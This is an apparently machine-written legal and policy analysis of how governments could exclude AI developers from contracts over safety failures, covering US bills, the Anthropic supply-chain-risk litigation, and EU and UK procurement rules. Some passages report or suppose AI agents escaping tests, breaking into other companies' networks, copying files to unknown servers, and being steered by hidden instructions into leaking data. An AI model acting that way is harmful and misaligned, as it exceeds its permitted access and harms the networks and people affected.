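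Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act on July 23, 2026. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) records its referral to two House committees that day. *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* (Kelley, 2026) reports that in August a cosponsor pushed for a committee vote in September and for new language on containing models. News coverage up to December 2 reported no such vote.

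Trahan has since been rewriting the bill. As introduced, it would stop states from imposing new obligations on developers for risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reports. This might block enforcement of parts of California's SB 53 and so remove one source of civil judgments. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026), an outline Trahan released on November 19 would preserve stricter state laws, but she had not yet published the full text. The bill will expire if it doesn't pass before the new Congress begins in January 2027, so its supporters will probably have to reintroduce it.

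### Would the Hawley-Murphy bill create convictions?

The AI Agent Accountability Act would make it easier to convict a developer after its AI system hacked someone. Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Chris Murphy, a Democrat, announced it on October 1, 2026. According to MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking*, developers would be criminally and civilly liable if they knew, or had reason to know, that an agent was capable of hacking and failed to take reasonable precautions against it. Published summaries of the bill mention no exclusion from contracts.

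A corporate felony conviction under the bill would require an agency to consider exclusion. The agency's official would still have to decide whether the conviction showed a lack of integrity. A developer that ignored its own engineers' warnings would have a poor defense. But the phrase "had reason to know" could also cover a developer that was merely careless, and a conviction for carelessness would be weaker evidence that the government couldn't trust the developer.

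Under this standard, OpenAI might have faced a serious case over Hugging Face. It was testing its agents' hacking abilities, so it could hardly have denied knowing about those abilities. The dispute would have been over whether its precautions were reasonable. But the Constitution forbids retroactive criminal laws, so the bill could not make the July attack a crime.

The bill would also apply to companies that run agents built by others. A defense contractor could face charges if it knowingly ran an agent that recklessly damaged another company's network. Dickinson Wright's *It Wasn’t Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026) reports that one large AI provider now makes business customers "solely responsible" for its AI's mistakes. Such a term could shift the financial cost to the contractor, but it could not protect the developer from prosecution for its own conduct. If only the contractor were convicted,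 an official might exclude it and keep buying from the developer.

Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) still listed the measure as a proposal in mid-November. Like the FRONTIER Act, it will expire in January unless Congress acts.

The Stop Rogue AI Act would make more direct use of federal purchasing. It would give the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) a year to write standards for AI agents. According to Axios' *New bill cracks down on AI agents after Hugging Face breach* (2026), the standards would be voluntary for most organizations, but the bill would push companies bidding for federal contracts to meet them. An agency could then reject a bidder that fell short without debarring it, and the bidder could improve and bid again.

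### A clause that might work

Congress could add a ban modeled on the Clean Air Act to a future version of the FRONTIER Act. The core of it might read:

> No agency may sign a new contract or place a new order for a frontier model if a court has found that its developer knowingly lied about the model's safety tests or knowingly concealed a critical safety incident. The ban covers every model that relies on the same controls. It ends when the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security certifies that the developer has corrected those controls and any false statement. The Under Secretary must decide within 60 days of a request, and the developer may appeal to a court. An agency head may exempt a specific use for six months and renew the exemption once, but must publish the reasons.

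Suppose Northlake announces that outside experts tested its new model when none did. The Justice Department sues, and a court finds 14 months later that Northlake knowingly lied. Agencies must stop placing new orders that day. The ban applies to the model regardless of the seller, so agencies can't buy it through a cloud company either. Northlake hires outside testers, fixes a weakness they find and corrects its report. If this takes three months and the Under Secretary uses the full 60 days, Northlake is eligible again after about five months.

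The clause would have done nothing during the 14 months before the ruling, so it should preserve the existing power to suspend contractors.

Settlements are harder to handle because Northlake might pay a large penalty on condition that no court makes a finding against it. Congress could make such a settlement trigger the ban, but this would give companies a strong reason to refuse settlements and would delay repairs. Congress could reasonably compromise by letting the Justice Department settle without a ban only if the developer admitted the facts and accepted an outside monitor. Some developers would still escape exclusion, but agencies would learn what had happened.

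An honest accident would not trigger the clause, even if it did serious harm. Many people would consider that too lenient, because a careless developer might be more dangerous than one that lied about a minor test. Officials could still debar the careless developer under the ordinary rules, which give them wider discretion and use a test of present responsibility.

The clause should cover incidents during testing. The AI Kill Switch Act, another House bill, would exempt incidents during structured testing from its reporting duty, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill Into House Democratic* (2026). The Hugging Face attack began in a test, so a ban with the same exception could let a developer hide a similar attack without losing any federal business.

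Requiring a court finding would make it harder for an administration to use the ban against a developer it disliked for other reasons. A friendly administration could still protect a developer by not bringing a case. The FRONTIER Act would partly fix this by letting state attorneys general who join its reporting system sue under the federal law. But a federal lawsuit over the same violations would pause the state's case, so an administration could file one and pursue it slowly. Congress could close this gap by letting the state's case resume if the federal one made no progress within a year.

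The Under Secretary could also certify a favored developer's repairs too quickly. Requiring a public explanation and an independent test report would make this harder to hide, but neither would help much if the office had no technical staff.

### Where do the parties stand?

Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November 2026 and generally favor binding rules for frontier AI. Representative Ted Lieu, the incoming chair of the House Democratic caucus, is drafting a bill on testing, audits and disclosure. *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After 'Rogue AI' Incident* (Krishnan, 2026) reports that at a September hearing, Senator Richard Blumenthal dismissed the White House's "morally binding" accord with AI companies as unenforceable. But Democrats' published proposals mostly rely on fines, audits, reporting duties and powers to shut down dangerous systems, and none of this shows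 that they want to exclude developers from contracts.

Republicans are more divided. President Trump has repeatedly rejected new AI regulation, and many Republicans in Congress emphasize competition with China, according to MeriTalk's *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules*. But Hawley wants companies to pay for the harm their agents cause, and Obernolte co-wrote the FRONTIER Act, which includes a criminal penalty. In April the Senate Judiciary Committee unanimously approved Hawley's GUARD Act, which would impose criminal penalties on companies whose chatbots engage in sexually explicit conduct with minors, according to his office's *Senator Hawley's GUARD Act to Protect Kids from AI Chatbots Passes Committee* (2026). Republicans will evidently support punishing AI companies for some harms, though protecting children attracts broader agreement than regulating safety tests.

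*Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Hendrix, 2026) cites a survey in which 77 percent of Democrats and 53 percent of Republicans said the government had done too little to regulate AI. The question did not concern federal contracts, so it is only indirect evidence of support for excluding developers from them.

The Democratic majorities in Congress are too small to pass a ban alone. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) counts at least 259 Democrats in the House and 56 in the Senate. Democrats would need four Republican senators to overcome a filibuster. If the president vetoed the ban and every member voted, an override would take 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate, so Democrats would need up to 31 House Republicans and 11 Republican senators.

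A bipartisan bill therefore has the best chance, but bipartisan support for the FRONTIER Act is uncertain. Lau and colleagues cite a Politico report that Obernolte had not agreed to Trahan's changes and that she might proceed without him. Supporters of an exclusion clause could try to attach it to the annual defense authorization act, which often contains contracting rules and almost always passes Congress. Trump would then have to accept the clause or veto the whole defense bill.

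## Are supply chain risk orders a faster route than debarment?

A supply chain risk order can exclude an AI developer within days, but so can a suspension or a proposed debarment. The order's main advantage is that the official does not have to prove misconduct. In September 2026 a federal appeals court let the Pentagon exclude Anthropic, without any finding of hostile intent, over restrictions the company had openly built into its models. The same power might apply to a developer whose safeguards fail, although the statutes fit some failures much better than others.

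### The three powers

Only the Pentagon can use section 3252 of Title 10. Congress passed the original version in the defense authorization act for 2011 because it worried that suppliers could slip counterfeit parts or malicious code into military networks. The section lets the Secretary of War keep a source out of national security systems, such as those used for intelligence or for commanding forces. It covers only the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage the system, maliciously introduce an unwanted function or otherwise subvert it. The secretary must consult procurement officials, find in writing that less intrusive measures are not reasonably available, and notify Congress. The statute does not require the secretary to warn the company.

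Section 4713 of Title 41, part of the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 (FASCSA), gives a similar power to the head of every executive agency. The power covers information technology generally, including cloud services, and the risk can come from "any person". The agency must normally tell the company what it is considering and allow 30 days for a response. If an urgent national security interest requires it, the agency head can act first and complete those steps afterward.

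FASCSA also allows orders that cover many agencies at once, under section 1323 of Title 41. The interagency Federal Acquisition Security Council recommends excluding a company or product, and the company has 30 days to respond. The Secretary of Homeland Security, the Secretary of War and the Director of National Intelligence can then each issue an order for the agencies they oversee. If all three do so, the exclusion covers the whole executive branch.

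FAR clause 52.204-30 puts these orders into contracts. A contractor needs a waiver to supply a prohibited product or use one to perform the contract. It must check SAM.gov for new orders at least every three months and report any violation it finds. According to Mondaq, it can generally keep using the product in unrelated commercial work. Unlike the rules on debarment, the clause has no exception for off-the-shelf products. An order naming the model made by Northlake, the invented developer from earlier sections, would therefore stop a cloud company from selling that model to the agencies the order covers.

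| | Debarment | 10 U.S.C. 3252 | 41 U.S.C. 4713 | Multi-agency orders, 41 U.S.C. 1323 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Required finding | A cause listed in the FAR that makes exclusion necessary | An "adversary" may sabotage or subvert a national security system | "Any person" may sabotage or manipulate information technology | Same risk as section 4713 |
| Decision-maker | Suspending and debarring official | Secretary of War | Agency head | Three senior officials, after the Council's recommendation |
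| Notice to the company | When the exclusion begins, with 30 days to respond | None in the statute | Before the exclusion, with 30 days to respond | Before the order, with 30 days to respond |
| Urgent cases | Official can suspend at once | No exception needed | Agency head can act before giving notice | No express exception |
| Scope | New contracts and grants across the executive branch | The Pentagon's national security systems | The agency's technology purchases, including subcontracts | Up to the whole executive branch |
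| Length | Usually up to three years | No fixed term | No fixed term; annual review | No fixed term; annual review |
| Court | Federal district court | Federal district court | D.C. Circuit, within 60 days | D.C. Circuit, within 60 days |

Section 4713 is therefore slower than a proposed debarment unless the agency head finds the case urgent. It appeals to agencies because refusing a contract term is not a cause for debarment, and Anthropic had committed no crime and breached no federal contract.

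### How a contract dispute became a security case

Judge Rita Lin set out the history in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Defense and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. Claude Gov, the version for national security customers, had a looser usage policy than the commercial version. It allowed offensive cyber operations, for example, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. With those limits in place, the Pentagon gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting.

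In the fall of 2025 Anthropic and the Pentagon discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a Pentagon AI platform. The Pentagon asked Anthropic to replace its restrictions with permission for "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept the two on surveillance and autonomous weapons. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote to officials that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare and that lawmakers had not anticipated what AI makes possible when they wrote surveillance law. He repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

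At a meeting on February 24, 2026, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and gave Anthropic three days to accept the term. He said that if it refused, he would designate the company a supply chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without restrictions. Amodei refused publicly on February 26.

The next afternoon President Trump ordered every agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving agencies such as the Pentagon six months to phase it out. Hegseth then announced that he was ordering the supply chain risk designation, and that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity with Anthropic".

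The paperwork followed quickly. On March 2, Under Secretary Emil Michael, who had been negotiating the contract, signed a four-page risk memo. Hegseth made the formal determinations on March 3, and on March 4 Anthropic received two letters, one under section 3252 and one under section 4713. Michael emailed Amodei that morning about the latest contract draft, writing, "I think we are very close here." On March 5, the Pentagon's chief information officer ordered the removal of Anthropic's products within 180 days.

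### The Pentagon's reasons

The Pentagon feared that Claude might refuse to work during a military operation, when a commander can't pause to negotiate with a software supplier and a refusal could cost lives. Michael wrote that the Pentagon would be operating a "black box", since nobody can fully inspect how a large AI model makes its decisions. Testing before deployment might miss a restriction that appeared only in rare circumstances.

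Officials pointed to three events. Claude had refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention in 2025. At a meeting that December, according to Michael, Anthropic's leaders said the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time to seek an exception to one of its limits. An Anthropic executive had also asked another contractor questions that challenged the use of Claude in a military operation. The government also argued that ordinary purchasing decisions would not address the risk Anthropic posed as a subcontractor.

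The evidence for these fears was mixed. The CDC had been using the commercial model, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem. Before the designation, Amodei told the Pentagon that Anthropic had no objection to the operation. Michael also warned in his memo that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude during an operation. Anthropic submitted evidence that it could not access a deployed model, and the government did not dispute that evidence. The government then relied on a narrower fear, that Anthropic might secretly alter a future model before delivering it.

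Even the narrower fear is a good reason for the Pentagon to buy from someone else, and Lin accepted that it could. It is harder to say whether that fear justifies an order that also stops other contractors from using Claude in their defense work.

### The California rulings

Anthropic sued in two courts on March 9. It challenged the section 4713 determination directly in the D.C. Circuit, as FASCSA requires, and challenged the section 3252 designation and the two social media orders before Judge Lin in California. On March 26, Lin temporarily blocked the designation and both orders. She called the government's theory "Orwellian", according to Mondaq's *Two Courts, Two Postures*.

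Her final ruling, on August 27, went against the government on nearly every claim. She held that section 3252 is about covert sabotage and hacking, and that a supplier does not become an "adversary" by openly insisting on contract terms. The Pentagon had also skipped its own safeguards. Its regulations require the under secretary for intelligence to write a risk assessment, but Michael wrote it instead. Hegseth's notices to Congress did not discuss less intrusive measures.

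Lin found that due process required giving Anthropic notice and a chance to respond beforehand. She also reasoned that, given the chance, Anthropic could easily have corrected the Pentagon's mistaken belief that the company controlled deployed models.

She also found that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for its speech. Michael had written that the risk increased when the company acted in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press", and Hegseth had accused it of "arrogance". The government conceded that no statute authorized Hegseth's ban on all commercial dealings with Anthropic.

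Lin made the injunction permanent. National Law Review reported no further action in that case after the D.C. Circuit's decision.

### Why the appeals court upheld the exclusion

The D.C. Circuit had already shown sympathy for the Pentagon's position in April, when it refused to suspend the section 4713 determination while the case was pending. The court contrasted "a relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" with judicial interference in military purchasing during an active conflict, as quoted in Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

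In the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, ruled for the Pentagon on September 25. The two judges had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of section 3252, according to the Associated Press' *Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic a Supply Chain Risk* (2026), but held that FASCSA is broader.

Under FASCSA, a product carries a supply chain risk if someone might "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, extract data, or otherwise manipulate" it to disrupt or manipulate how it works. The majority relied on "otherwise manipulate", which it took to mean "arrange, operate, or control". On that reading, Anthropic manipulates Claude by training restrictions into it. The judges did not doubt the company's "noble intentions" but considered its motive irrelevant.

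The wording gives the majority a respectable argument. Congress already had section 3252 when it wrote FASCSA, and it broadened the definition by replacing "an adversary" with "any person" and "subvert" with "manipulate". But if a company manipulates a product whenever it arranges how the product works, the definition already covers anyone who introduces an unwanted function, and the word "maliciously" has no effect.

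The majority then asked only whether Hegseth's judgment was reasonable, and found that the CDC refusals and the disagreement over the military operation gave him "ample support". Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) adds that the government had dropped its claim about deployed models, but the court considered it enough that Anthropic trained Claude and could supply updates.

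The Pentagon had not given Anthropic the advance notice that section 4713 normally requires. Hegseth had declared the matter urgent, according to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*. The majority called the procedural failures harmless because earlier notice would not have changed Hegseth's decision. It rejected Anthropic's due process claim because the Pentagon promptly explained the exclusion and let the company contest it afterward.

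This is the weakest part of the ruling, because the more firmly an official has made up his mind, the easier it is to show that listening to the company would have been pointless. The claim of urgency is also hard to reconcile with the Pentagon's plan to keep using Claude for up to six months, which left ample time for a 30-day response. The government could answer that it had to keep using Claude to avoid disrupting operations but also had to stop new dependence on it immediately. That would not explain why Michael was still trying to sign a contract on March 4.

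The majority also found no retaliation. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that the judges saw a contract dispute, in which the Pentagon excluded a supplier for refusing a term the Pentagon considered essential. Michael's memo partly supports that reading, because it lists Anthropic's terms of service first among the reasons for the growing risk, but it also lists the company's conduct in the press. The Pentagon might have excluded Anthropic over the contract alone, but the memo makes it hard to rule out speech as a factor.

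### The dissent and the petition for rehearing

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson had called the designation "spectacular overreach" at oral argument in May, according to Law&Crime's *Judge surprisingly unloads on Hegseth's 'spectacular overreach'*. In her dissent, she argued that Congress meant FASCSA to stop threats such as sabotage by foreign adversaries, not to cover an American company that openly builds safety restrictions into its product. Under the majority's reading, she wrote, a contractor must "Agree to the Secretary's demands or risk being designated a national security threat", as quoted in MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*.

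On October 13 Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. According to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*, Anthropic argues that the ruling could reach "every government contractor" and conflicts with the circuit's own due process decisions, that Hegseth bypassed the notice requirements, and that the majority ignored evidence of retaliation.

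One such decision may be *Hesai Technology v. Department of Defense*, issued on August 18, five weeks before the Anthropic ruling. As Lin described it, the D.C. Circuit held that the Pentagon should have given a Chinese company a chance to respond before labeling it a Chinese military company, and refused to presume that a response would have made no difference. But the court left the label in place while the Pentagon reconsidered, so a similar result for Anthropic might not end its exclusion immediately.

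The government filed its opposition on November 18. It argued that the case raises no legal question of broad significance (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). This is hard to defend because the majority's definition applies to every executive agency and every supplier of information technology. The government can better argue that the facts are unusual, because few suppliers publicly refuse a military customer's terms.

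In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expects the full court to take Anthropic's case, citing three major cases since 2018 in which it reversed panel rulings that favored the executive branch. Those cases only modestly support the prediction, since appeals courts deny most requests for full-court review.

By late November the court had not announced a decision. The Pentagon could therefore keep Claude out of its own systems and out of the work contractors did for it, while Lin's injunction protected Anthropic from the president's wider ban. Enforcement against contractors was still uneven. Steptoe reported on October 19 that the Pentagon had not posted a formal exclusion order on SAM.gov, which it would need to do before it could apply the exclusion broadly.

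### Could the same power reach a safety failure?

The statutes fit best when a weak safeguard would let an outsider tamper with a model. Suppose hackers could hide instructions in documents that Northlake's model reads, and make it send them an agency's files. The hackers would count as "any person" under section 4713, and they would be extracting data. An agency could use that section without relying on the D.C. Circuit's broad reading or accusing Northlake of anything. If the hackers worked for a hostile government, the Pentagon could probably use section 3252 too.

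The agency would still have to show that exclusion was necessary and that less intrusive measures would not be enough. If every leading model had the same weakness, it would be hard to justify excluding only Northlake.

The case is harder when a developer's agents break into systems on their own. Suppose Northlake's agent escapes from a test and breaks into another company's servers, as OpenAI's agents did at Hugging Face. Federal law ordinarily counts companies, but not software, as persons, so the agency would have to identify something that Northlake or its staff might do to the product.

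The statute covers a person who *maliciously* introduces an "unwanted function". An agent's tendency to break into other networks seems to be an unwanted function, but Northlake did not want it either. Mondaq's summary of the definition omits "maliciously", which makes the statute look easier to apply to accidents than it is.

The agency would therefore rely on "otherwise manipulate", as the Pentagon did. It could argue that Northlake controls its agent's behavior through training, and that Northlake's reasons don't matter. Northlake could reply that Anthropic's restrictions worked as intended, while the escape was an accident. A court that ignores a company's motive may still care whether it acted on purpose. The statute's phrase "so as to" could support either side, because it can describe an aim or a result.

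The agency would also need to connect the escape to its own technology. A break-in at another company does not by itself disrupt anything the government bought. The agency could argue that the same agent might behave the same way inside a federal network. That argument would be stronger if the agency used agents on systems where they could do real damage, and weak if the agency used only a chatbot with no access to other systems.

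Some safety failures fall outside the definition of supply chain risk. If Northlake's public chatbot helps a stranger plan a crime, no one has manipulated a federal system. If Northlake lies about a test but its product works properly, an official would do better to use debarment, which deals directly with honesty.

### Is the speed worth the weaker process?

The best case for a supply chain order is an emergency in which many contractors are using a dangerous model. Suppose a Northlake agent inside a defense contractor's network starts copying files to unknown servers. The Secretary of War could find that the situation was urgent and direct contractors to exclude the model from their Pentagon work. A suspension would leave existing contracts running and might not cover off-the-shelf sales.

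In other cases an agency needs the power less. It can turn off a model on its own network without excluding anyone, and a contract can let it suspend use until the developer fixes a fault.

Anthropic's case shows the drawback of designating a company before hearing its response. The Pentagon later stopped defending its main technical claim. A 30-day exchange might have exposed the mistake before the designation, though Hegseth might still have chosen to exclude the company on other grounds.

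Debarment is also better at encouraging repairs, because section 4713 does not set out anything like an administrative agreement. After repairing its test environment, Northlake could ask the agency to reconsider, but reconsideration can be slow. Anthropic received its notice on March 4 and reported receiving the Pentagon's decision on reconsideration on June 4, according to the docket published by the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse.

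A supply chain risk order can harm a company much more than an ordinary debarment. By its own estimate, Anthropic stood to lose "multiple billions of dollars" in 2026 revenue from the combined actions, and more than 100 business customers had contacted it with concerns. Much of the threatened loss came from the ban on commercial dealings, which had no legal basis. Still, the episode suggests that a security label can frighten private customers in a way that losing a few federal contracts would not.

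A powerful sanction is useful for safety only if officials apply it to unsafe conduct, and here the Pentagon applied it to Anthropic for keeping restrictions the company considered necessary for safety. The majority's reasoning also gives developers an incentive to leave restrictions out of their models, where they would actually prevent misuse. Anthropic's contractual limits worried the court partly because the company was "willing and able" to enforce them through training, so a developer could reduce its legal risk by writing a restriction only into its usage policy.

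The government can fairly answer that it has no duty to buy a product that refuses lawful orders, and that a private company should not decide which military operations proceed. A developer can also sell the military a less restricted version while keeping strict safeguards for the public, as Anthropic did with Claude Gov. The ruling therefore threatens safeguards in government models more directly than those in public models.

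Supply chain risk orders could also discourage developers from talking openly about risk. Foretek (2026) reports in *'America First' Think Tank Backs Pentagon In Anthropic Fight* that a Trump-aligned group urged the court not to rehear the case and cited Anthropic's own statements about the dangers of frontier AI. A developer that expects officials to use its warnings against it has a reason to publish fewer of them.

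Congress could reduce these problems by amending FASCSA. It could state that a restriction the developer has disclosed to the agency is not manipulation. The agency could then still reject the product, but it could not label the developer a security risk. Congress could also add a developer's containment failures to the definition of risk, so that officials would not have to stretch "manipulate" to cover an accident. And it could make any urgent order expire after 60 days unless the agency had heard the company's response and answered it in writing.

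## Could AI safety breaches exclude a bidder under EU and UK procurement law?

Public buyers in the EU and the UK could probably exclude an AI developer over a serious safety breach if they could show dishonesty or gross carelessness. Both systems let buyers reject a bidder for professional misconduct, even without a conviction. But exclusion would rarely be automatic, and a developer that repaired its controls could usually keep bidding. The UK also has a national debarment list. In 2025 the government began investigating whether to add companies linked to the Grenfell Tower fire to it, but paused those investigations within months to protect a criminal inquiry.

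### The EU's exclusion grounds

In the EU, the public body running a tender decides whether to exclude a bidder. In Directive 2014/24/EU, *Article 57 Exclusion grounds* lists the mandatory and discretionary grounds, which each member state has written into its own law.

The mandatory grounds for exclusion would not normally cover an AI safety failure. A buyer must exclude a company after a final conviction for corruption, fraud against the EU's finances, money laundering, terrorist offenses, child labor, human trafficking or participation in a criminal organization. The duty also applies if the convicted person is a director or controls the company. A buyer must also exclude a company if a court or agency has made a final ruling that it has unpaid taxes.

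The discretionary grounds include bankruptcy, bid rigging and several kinds of misconduct. Member states can make any of them compulsory. Under the directive's preamble, buyers should pay particular attention to proportionality, and a minor irregularity should lead to exclusion only in exceptional circumstances. Unless a court sets another period, exclusion can last up to five years from a conviction or, on a discretionary ground, up to three years from "the relevant event".

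A company can avoid exclusion through self-cleaning, which means proving that it is reliable despite its misconduct. It must have paid or promised compensation, cooperated with investigators to explain the facts fully, and changed its technology, organization or staff to prevent a repeat. This resembles the American test of present responsibility, but an EU buyer that finds the evidence sufficient must not exclude the company. In *RTS infra* (2021), the Court of Justice of the European Union held that a bidder can wait for the buyer to raise the misconduct before offering this evidence, unless national law or the tender documents require it earlier.

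One buyer's decision does not bind the others, so a developer could lose a hospital contract in Lyon and win one in Lille on the same facts. The European Commission's *Questions and answers on the EU Public Procurement Act* puts public purchasing at about €2.6 trillion a year, and its estimates of savings per buyer imply that there are about 47,000 public buyers.

### Which grounds might fit a safety breach?

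**Grave professional misconduct** is the exclusion ground that best fits AI safety breaches. In *Forposta* (2012), Poland's postal service had excluded bidders under a national rule that automatically disqualified companies after certain contract terminations. The Court of Justice rejected that rule, holding that grave misconduct normally means wrongful intent or "negligence of a certain gravity" and that the buyer must assess the particular company's conduct. But it interpreted professional misconduct broadly, as any wrongful conduct that affects a company's professional credibility.

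A developer might therefore commit grave misconduct by breaking a voluntary safety framework, even if it broke no law. If managers skipped a promised test and hid the omission, a buyer would have good evidence of intent. If AI agents escaped because an engineer misconfigured a network, the developer may have shown only ordinary carelessness. Senator Hawley's allegation that OpenAI kept testing after detecting rogue behavior falls between these cases. A buyer could treat that conduct as serious negligence if the facts supported the allegation.

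**Deficiencies in an earlier public contract** count only if they were significant or persistent, concerned a substantive requirement, and led to early termination, damages or a comparable sanction. A developer's lapse would qualify only if a public contract had required the safeguard. The ground can cover physical safety. In *Meca Srl v Comune di Napoli* (2019), Naples had ended a school catering contract after a food poisoning outbreak, and the caterer challenged the termination. The Court of Justice of the European Union held that Italy could not stop the city from judging the caterer's reliability merely because that challenge was pending. A developer therefore could not avoid exclusion just by suing over a terminated contract.

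**Misrepresentation** covers serious false statements about exclusion grounds or a bidder's qualifications. If a buyer accepts only developers whose models have passed outside tests, and a developer invents a result, the buyer could exclude that developer without proving anything about the model. A related ground covers negligently supplying misleading information that could materially influence the award. This is useful for AI because a sales team might repeat a false safety claim without knowing that the engineers never ran the test.

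**Environmental, social and labor violations** are a separate ground, but the AI Act does not obviously belong to any of those three fields. A buyer could use this ground against a developer whose data center illegally polluted a river, but would have much more difficulty using it against one whose AI agents broke into a hospital's network.

### Would an AI Act fine be enough?

The AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to test them, protect them from attackers, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. The Commission can fine a developer up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. Its power to impose these fines was due to begin on August 2, 2026, so courts have had almost no time to consider how a fine affects public contracts.

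The closest comparison is competition law. A paper published by the OECD explains that EU competition decisions do not themselves address bidder exclusion, which procurement rules govern. Presumably, a fine under the AI Act would likewise not itself exclude the developer, but buyers could use it as evidence.

In *Generali-Providencia* (2014), a case about a Hungarian insurance tender, the Court of Justice of the European Union accepted that a competition violation can be grave professional misconduct, particularly if an authority has fined the company for it. The preamble to the current directive also gives competition violations as an example, as the Court noted in *Delta Antrepriză* (2019). The preamble does not mention AI safety, so a buyer would have to argue by analogy that a safety breach qualifies too.

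The analogy is fairly good, because the Commission may fine a model developer only if it finds that the developer acted intentionally or negligently, which overlaps with the test in *Forposta*. A fine for concealing a dangerous incident should therefore be strong evidence of grave misconduct. A fine for submitting incomplete paperwork would be much weaker evidence, because negligence can be too slight to count as grave.

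Buyers can prove misconduct by any "appropriate means", so they don't have to wait for a fine. But few hospitals or city councils could investigate an AI developer themselves, so most would probably rely on the Commission. The Commission can also close a case by accepting binding commitments from the developer. Buyers would then know what the developer had promised to fix, but would have no official finding that it had broken the law.

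A Commission decision could also extend the period of exclusion. In *Vossloh Laeis* (2018), a supplier to Munich's public utility had taken part in a cartel that sold rail equipment. The Court held that the three-year limit on exclusion ran from the competition authority's decision, not from the end of the cartel. It also held that a company seeking to prove its reliability must cooperate with the buyer as well as with investigators. If the same rules apply to the AI Act, a developer could not refuse to show a buyer the Commission's decision by arguing that it had already cooperated with the Commission.

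The Commission has its own exclusion system for contracts and grants paid from the EU budget. *RH v European Commission* (General Court of the European Union, 2026) concerned one such exclusion, for grave professional misconduct, after an inquiry by the EU's anti-fraud office. The Commission could therefore both fine a developer and refuse it EU money, while a city council spending its own funds would decide separately whether to exclude it.

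### The proposed rewrite

On September 9, 2026, the Commission proposed replacing the directive and two related ones with a single regulation. According to Crowell & Moring's *European Commission Proposes Overhaul Of EU Public Procurement Rules* (2026), buyers could under the proposal exclude a company that was not reliable enough on security or public safety. A developer whose agents repeatedly escaped from tests might fall under this ground without any finding of misconduct. The Commission's main concern seems to be foreign threats, since its examples of security risks include espionage, foreign interference and overreliance on suppliers outside the EU, as well as cyberattacks.

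The European Commission's draft *Explanatory Memorandum*, which leaked in July, would have let buyers prove unreliability with assessments from national authorities, so a buyer could have relied on a government laboratory's evaluation of a model. The draft would also have raised the maximum length of discretionary exclusions from three years to five. It would have extended the environmental, social and labor ground for exclusion to legal obligations tied to the EU's strategic goals, which might have included parts of the AI Act. The adopted proposal may differ on all these points.

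Under the adopted proposal, companies could no longer use self-cleaning after a conviction for a listed crime, but they could still use it on discretionary grounds. Mondaq's *New EU Public Procurement Regime* (2026) describes another provision that would let a buyer assume a bidder lacks the necessary professional ability if the buyer learns that the bidder is a security concern. This provision might be harsher on developers because it is part of the rules on qualifications, whereas self-cleaning is a defense to exclusion grounds.

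The EU institutions aim to finish negotiations by the end of 2027 (National Law Review, *EU Public Procurement Act*), and the new rules would realistically apply from 2029 or 2030 (The Legal 500, *EU Public Procurement Is Changing*, 2026). A proposed second Cybersecurity Act would add exclusion grounds for high-risk technology suppliers, according to the Austrian Ministry of Justice's list of pending EU laws (2026). That proposal is closer in purpose to the American supply chain orders.

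### The UK's grounds and its debarment list

The Procurement Act 2023 replaced the EU-based rules in England, Wales and Northern Ireland in February 2025. Its mandatory grounds for exclusion include convictions for fraud, bribery, slavery offenses and corporate manslaughter. Corporate manslaughter could apply to a safety failure that involved no dishonesty, but only if an AI accident killed someone and a court convicted the developer.

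The discretionary grounds for exclusion include poor performance of a public contract, misleading a buyer during a tender, environmental offenses, threats to national security and professional misconduct. Professional misconduct includes serious breaches of ethical or professional standards that apply to the supplier, even if those standards are not mandatory. This helps the case against a developer that breaks a voluntary commitment. The developer could reply that a policy it wrote for itself is not a professional standard. That argument would be harder to make about the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which 16 companies made at a 2024 summit that the UK and South Korea co-hosted.

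The buyer must also decide that the circumstances behind the ground are continuing or likely to occur again, and must let the company respond first. Compensation, new managers and better controls count in the company's favor. The same test applies after a conviction, so a reformed company can avoid exclusion even on a mandatory ground.

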